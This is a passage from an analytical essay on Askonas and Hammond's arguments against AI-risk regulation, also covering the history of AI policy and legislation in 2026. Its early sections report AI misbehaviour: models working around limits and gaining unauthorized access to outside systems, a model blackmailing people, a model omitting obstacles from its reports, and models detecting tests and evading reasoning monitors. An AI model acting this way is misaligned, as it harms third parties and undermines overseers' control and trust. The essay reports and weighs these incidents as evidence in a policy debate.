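Askonas and Hammond's other reason is that language models differ from the AI in the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone to make more of them. They think such stories assumed a powerful AI with little grasp of context, whereas language models became useful because they have so much context. If someone asks for more efficient paperclip production, a good model will interpret the request as a human employee would, as excluding any plan that kills people. The grasp of context that makes the models useful might therefore also make them safe. Askonas and Hammond admitted that the research was at an early stage, but found it promising that better performance seemed to improve alignment "out of the box".

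Askonas and Hammond are a little unfair to the original argument. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the paperclip example famous, wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Con artists, similarly, understand their victims and still cheat them. Askonas and Hammond therefore also need to show that a model that understands a limit will respect it, and events in 2026 test that claim.

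Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Typically, Claude could not finish a task within its limits and worked around one instead of stopping. According to a Korean summary of the report, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the tasks included ordinary ones such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating clearly which targets and actions it allowed. This is a problem for Askonas and Hammond's argument that nobody would need to spell out such limits.

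A month earlier, Anthropic had analysed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

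The researchers also showed individual results from the episode to separate copies of the same model, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. So the model could read the context correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task seems to have skewed its reading. This is stronger evidence against the context argument than a simple misunderstanding would be.

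These incidents are still far from a machine turning on humanity. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, although a first scan showed no sign of internet access in most of those transcripts. The incidents are examples of unintended consequences rather than runaway growth. But the paperclip maximizer also acts without hostility to people, pursuing its task and disregarding the harm. Anthropic calls a much milder version of this in Claude "recklessness".

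Newer models do better, as Askonas and Hammond would predict. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are allowed to touch. Without the public version's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

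Companies change both the alignment training and the capability from one model to the next, so comparing releases can't separate their effects. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and it thinks the training may explain some of the improvement.

An earlier problem with Claude suggests that human context can also do harm. Claude had resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Such stories are part of human context, so a model that learns from everything people write learns them too. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

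*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions, so here too people had to spell out what a good employee would do without being told.

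OpenAI's system card for the model, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Detecting a test shows a grasp of context, and it makes good test results harder to trust. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to try. Overall, though, GPT-6 Astra broke fewer restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

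A more modest version of the context argument fits these results. A model that understands what people want is probably easier to train to respect those wants than the literal-minded machine in the thought experiment. But someone still has to train the model and check whether the training worked.

### Rationality, God's image and idols

When Ball asked about the religious side of AI at the end of the interview, Askonas said that serious Christians worry less about the technology than about how its builders talk. He mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who replied "not yet" when asked whether he believed in God. Askonas said that many people in AI dismiss such remarks, while religious people take them as statements of intent.

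Askonas thinks talk of AI destroying or replacing humanity reflects a mistaken view of the human person. He says the rationalists, whose movement did much to start the field of AI safety, believe that reason makes people human. If being more rational means being more human, a machine much more rational than any person is superhuman by definition. Christians believe instead that people bear the image of God, which a machine doesn't acquire by being faster or cleverer than they are.

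This may explain the tone of some writing about AGI, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The runaway scenario requires a machine that is very good at getting things done and has the wrong goals. The machine doesn't have to be a person, or be worth more than one, just as a virus doesn't need the ability to reason to kill millions.

The argument applies more to replacement than to destruction. Askonas fears that a society which already thinks of the mind as a mechanism will have no use for most people once it has a better mechanism. The belief that humans are made in God's image won't make a client hire a human freelancer when a model does the job as well for less, but it could affect how a society treats people whom nobody hires. By Askonas's own account of tradition, however, beliefs survive only while a way of life supports them, and he doesn't explain what would support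 this one once most people's work had lost its value.

His last point is about idolatry, which he describes as "casting our own agency and will into an object that we listen to". People used to do this with wood and stone, but AI can answer them. He calls it a bigger temptation to idolatry than any earlier technology. He reasons that if people can become so invested in astrology, a system with an enormous amount of knowledge will persuade them far more easily. Some believers also fear that something else is speaking through the machine. Askonas says only that some of these fears are more reasonable than others.

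The idolatry argument is mostly a prediction that some people will let a chatbot's answers replace their own reflection and will do what it suggests, so a reader can take it seriously without sharing Askonas's faith. If he is right, the prediction weakens his argument about the physical world, because software can act there without a robot if enough people follow its advice.

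## Whether controlling AI is more dangerous than AI

Askonas and Hammond opposed the pause that Musk and others wanted in 2023, partly because they doubted there would be a catastrophe. They also argued that trying to prevent one could do more harm than AI itself. They describe the harm safety rules cause as iatrogenic, the medical term for an injury caused by treatment. They write in American Affairs that an assessment of a rule should count the harm it does as well as the harm it prevents.

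They give two examples. The Food and Drug Administration judged the safety of Covid-19 vaccines without counting the people who would die waiting for a dose. Regulators who required child car seats counted the children the seats would save in crashes, but overlooked a much larger number who were never born because the rules made a third or fourth child more expensive.

### What the car seats cost

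Research supports the second example. In *Car Seats as Contraception*, Nickerson and Solomon (2024) studied state laws that require safety seats for children below a certain age. Many cars can't fit three of these seats in the back. Women with two children young enough to need them were 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect appeared only for third births, and only in households with a car and a man, where two adults would probably occupy the front, as we would expect if the lack of space in the back seat were the cause. Nickerson and Solomon estimate that the laws prevented 57 deaths in crashes and 8,000 births in 2017, or about 140 births for every death, and that they have prevented 145,000 births since 1980.

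The estimate of lives saved is less certain. *On Car Seats as Contraception* reproduces a passage of the study in which the most favourable estimate is 140 lives and most versions of the analysis can't rule out zero. Researchers at Ohio State University found some evidence that the laws saved lives, but they also had limited data.

The comparison also treats a birth that never happens as the same kind of loss as a death. The Institute for Family Studies' *This Item in Your Back Seat Might Reduce the Number of Kids*, published before the study, rejects this because a parent would much rather forgo another child than lose one. It also advises readers not to take the result too seriously until other researchers confirm it.

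A safety rule can do great harm that nobody counted. But Nickerson and Solomon could measure the harm in this case because they had decades of data from states with different laws. A state that dislikes the result can also loosen its law. Nobody has such data for AI rules. Collecting it first makes sense if a country could recover from the harm AI might do in the meantime, but it is no use if that harm is extinction.

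### From a pause to a world government

Askonas and Hammond worry most about the political consequences of controlling AI. AI brings economic and military advantages, so a country that slowed down alone would fall behind. Removing the existential risk would therefore take a global agreement, enforced against countries that refused it. A body with enough power to do that could become a tyranny. Askonas and Hammond find it disturbingly plausible that a "global totalitarian political order" could be built around technology, and they think even small steps towards one could sacrifice a great deal of freedom for a benefit that nobody can test.

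Askonas and Hammond add that the attempt could backfire, turning a *katechon*, Greek for a restraining force, into what they call a "hastener against its will". The term comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, where the katechon holds back the "lawless one" until the end of time. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later applied it to political powers. In Askonas and Hammond's example, apocalyptic talk about AI helps to create a world regime, which slows economic growth and makes the future look grim. People have fewer children, and the ageing society invents less and can't afford the technology to deal with climate change.

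Every link in that chain is uncertain, and the one about children looks doubtful, since South Korea's birth rate collapsed during decades of very fast growth. Askonas and Hammond also warn readers to be suspicious of arguments that rest on unlikely but enormously harmful events, yet their own argument rests on one, a world tyranny set up by people worried about AI. They could fairly answer that totalitarian states have existed and superintelligent machines have not, although no totalitarian state has ever governed the world.

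### What Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hendrycks wrote

Askonas and Hammond cite three writers to show that people in AI safety want this kind of power. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom they quote accurately. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his 2023 article for Time, he calls for a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train AI, with no exception for armies. He wants governments to track every GPU (the chips used to train AI) and to be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules. His plan is a treaty backed by force, which would leave national governments in place, but Askonas and Hammond don't exaggerate how far he would go.

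They wrongly say that Nick Bostrom proposed developing "ubiquitous surveillance or a unipolar world order". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, the police would have to stop all of the roughly 8,000 such people beforehand.

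Bostrom then describes the kind of system this might require, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and "freedom officers" check what it finds. He estimates that the system would cost around $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

The phrase that Askonas and Hammond quote comes from his abstract, where he says only that the hypothesis offers a new way to weigh the risks and benefits of such developments. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and says that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as better monitoring of biology labs.

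He does think, though, that the possibility of a black ball gives people some reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance. Both would take years to build, so a society that waited until it could see the danger might act too late. He admits that a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism" but says the risk might be worth taking. Askonas and Hammond could have quoted that instead and kept most of their point.

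The third writer is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. According to Askonas and Hammond, he suggests in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people might survive by creating an "AI Leviathan", a regime based on consent in which friendly AIs tame or destroy all the others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, summarizes the reasoning behind this, which is that people keep automating, the AI systems best at gaining influence spread furthest, and eventually nobody can reverse the process.

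This closely resembles Askonas's story about fertilizer. Individual farmers couldn't refuse it, and by the same logic individual companies and armies can't refuse AI. In his Compact essay, Askonas concluded that people should restrain innovation where it destroys. Restraining a technology that competitors force on one another takes some kind of collective control, but collective control of AI is what frightens him.

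### Two meanings of control

Askonas put the objection more carefully in his December 2024 interview with Lee and Ball. He said that people in AI safety mean two things by "controlling AI". The first is building systems that do what people tell them without nasty surprises. He regards this as a technical problem, and thinks the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation could do useful work on it. The second is controlling AI as a technology, through "social, political, and cultural engineering" that governs how it develops, which he called "terrifying". He said that such attempts have always gone badly, at a minimum destroying the technology and at worst producing totalitarian control.

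When Lee asked for an example, Askonas gave one from the nineteenth century. People then feared that the Industrial Revolution was out of control, and one solution, central planning, led to totalitarian communism. But Britain responded to the same fears with factory inspectors, legal trade unions and old-age pensions, and became more democratic as it did so.

Askonas's other example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he blames for a framework that "destroyed nuclear energy in the name of saving it". "Destroyed" is too strong, because American reactors still produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. But the country has finished very few reactors since the 1990s, partly because of regulation and partly because of high construction costs and slow growth in demand.

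Other conservatives draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 essay in American Affairs, argues that the United States won the nuclear race while keeping the technology under strict control, without letting just any entrepreneur with investors set up a weapons laboratory. The essay makes the government sound more careful than it was by saying that the country tested its warheads over uninhabited Pacific atolls. The United States exploded about 100 above ground in Nevada, and it moved the people of Bikini off their island before testing there. But the essay is right that strict control didn't stop the country from winning the race.

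Lee's own example of encryption controls in the 1990s may be the most useful. The government treated strong encryption as a military technology, so foreigners couldn't legally download the most secure version of the Netscape browser. Officials eventually saw this was silly and dropped the rule.

Something similar happened to the policy Askonas feared most. He thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had brought the country very close to a "carapace of social control". Among other things, the order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A law would have been harder to remove, and a world government harder still, so the strength of the case against control depends heavily on the kind of control.

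The two meanings also overlap. NIST does technical research when it designs a test for dangerous behaviour, but the same test becomes a way for the government to control the technology if a company has to pass it before releasing a model.

### The rules in the 2023 essay

Askonas and Hammond had crossed that line themselves. Their essay distinguishes between putting existing models to work throughout the economy, which they consider fairly safe and want to speed up, and building ever larger models, which they consider much riskier. For the larger models they suggest that:

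- the government could require developers to declare large training runs publicly and get approval before they start;
- NIST should help create standards for safety testing, and big companies should have to publish their safety standards;
- Washington should build its own supercomputing cluster, so that more researchers can study how large models work inside and the country doesn't come to depend on a single company.

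The approval requirement is effectively a licence. It goes well beyond *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order Trump signed three years later, which says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Limited rules are therefore possible by Askonas and Hammond's own account, and the argument about world government counts against such rules only if they tend to lead to one. They plausibly could, since approval in Washington does nothing about a training run in China, and supporters of the rule may next want a treaty and then a way to enforce it. But enforcement needn't involve watching everybody. Bostrom's imaginary bomb calls for cameras on every citizen because anyone could make it at home, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors can monitor.

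Governments can also abuse their power over AI without any safety law. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), the Trump administration declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain in February 2026 and barred it from government contracts, because the company wouldn't let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Askonas is right to worry about what politicians will do with leverage over AI companies, but here the administration got its leverage from procurement and national security powers and used it against a company's safety limits.

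### Open-weight models and China

Inspecting data centres does little to control an open-weight model after its release. In 2023, Askonas and Hammond wanted regulation "to prevent powerful models from going open source in the first place". They complained that Meta's LLaMA model, meant only for researchers, leaked within a week and that the company faced no penalty.

By December 2024, Askonas was telling Republicans to support open models. He wrote the first text with Hammond, so the demand for restrictions may have been more Hammond's than his. He had also come to think about the question mainly in terms of China. Many in Washington argued that the government should hold back any American model or chip that had even a 1% chance of helping China. Askonas thought this ignored how China would respond. Chinese companies that couldn't get the best Nvidia chips would learn to train models on mixed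 hardware and would buy Chinese chips, which would give the domestic industry a huge protected market. "Sanctions on Chinese AI is industrial policy for Chinese AI," he said. He added that if Americans stopped publishing models, Chinese ones would become the default for everyone who needs an open model.

That part of the forecast has held up very well. Ten days after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, followed by R1 in January 2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American models.

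His explanation is harder to confirm. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. This suggests that the restrictions pushed Chinese engineers to be more efficient, but it is not evidence about Chinese chips. Washington also did not ban open models. American companies mostly chose to keep their best models closed, so China could have taken the lead in open ones even without sanctions.

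Askonas's support for openness depended on how capable AI models were. The closer a model comes to producing new discoveries in chemistry on request, he said, the harder it is to defend publishing it, because terrorists could use it too. He thought openness had survived because AI was slow to reach that level. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability and gave it first to selected companies. By Askonas's reasoning, publishing the weights of such a model would be very hard to defend. Open models are only months behind, so his reasoning may soon count against the openness he recommended.

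### His forecasts

Askonas also told Lee and Ball that Republicans would care most about China, then AI censorship and political bias, then AI's effects on the economy, with existential risk far down the list. Most of what the administration did next fits that prediction. According to Dispatches, its July 2025 orders sped up the building of AI infrastructure, targeted "woke AI" and promoted exports of American AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

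He didn't list hacking, which eventually prompted the White House to act. The order of 2 June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This is voluntary under the White House text, though Dispatches describes the 30 days as a requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

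*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an almost identical order in late May, before Trump signed the final version. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying at the time that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Askonas had predicted that competition with other countries would outweigh most arguments for limits, and in this case it nearly prevented a voluntary limit.

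He also forecast that harm to children would drive state laws. He was thinking of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and of Republicans who regretted not regulating social media. California's laws only partly fit this forecast. In autumn 2025 the state passed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for minors, but it also passed SB 53, which covers catastrophes that kill or injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. New York has regulated frontier models too.

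Concern about children has mattered more on the right. Social conservatives helped defeat a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, and the 2025 essay in American Affairs develops their case. Like Askonas, it gives little weight to talk of extinction. It focuses instead on students who no longer write their own essays, chatbots that invent facts, people who fall in love with software, and harm for which nobody is responsible. It argues that most of these problems come from making AI talk like a friendly person rather than from what AI can do. It therefore proposes requiring a parent's or teacher's consent for minors to use chatbots and similar tools. Competition with China is not a reason to reject this, because a country can lead in robotics without having AI write children's homework.

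The rule would require adults to prove their age, which is an iatrogenic burden, and it would do nothing about rogue models, as the essay admits. But it clearly controls a technology, and it is hard to imagine it leading to a world tyranny. It would also fit the family manifesto that Askonas signed in January 2025.

The third forecast was that one event could activate apocalyptic fears and quickly change the politics. He expected something like an industrial accident or another story about a child, rather than an AI suddenly becoming superintelligent. In June 2026, the main bipartisan proposal in the House was still a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

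By September the mood had changed, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Four days later, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block models, though their draft would still override state laws. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

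Askonas was roughly right about the cause, though there were several events instead of one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, which is a kind of industrial accident. The SAFE AI Act it announces would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies that break the rules, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could go further than the act does.

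Democrats have still done most of the work on catastrophic risk. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee produced a framework for it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She talks about clear rules, outside checks and room for states to set their own safeguards, but doesn't mention extinction. As of early December 2026, the act is an outline, and Congress has passed none of these proposals.
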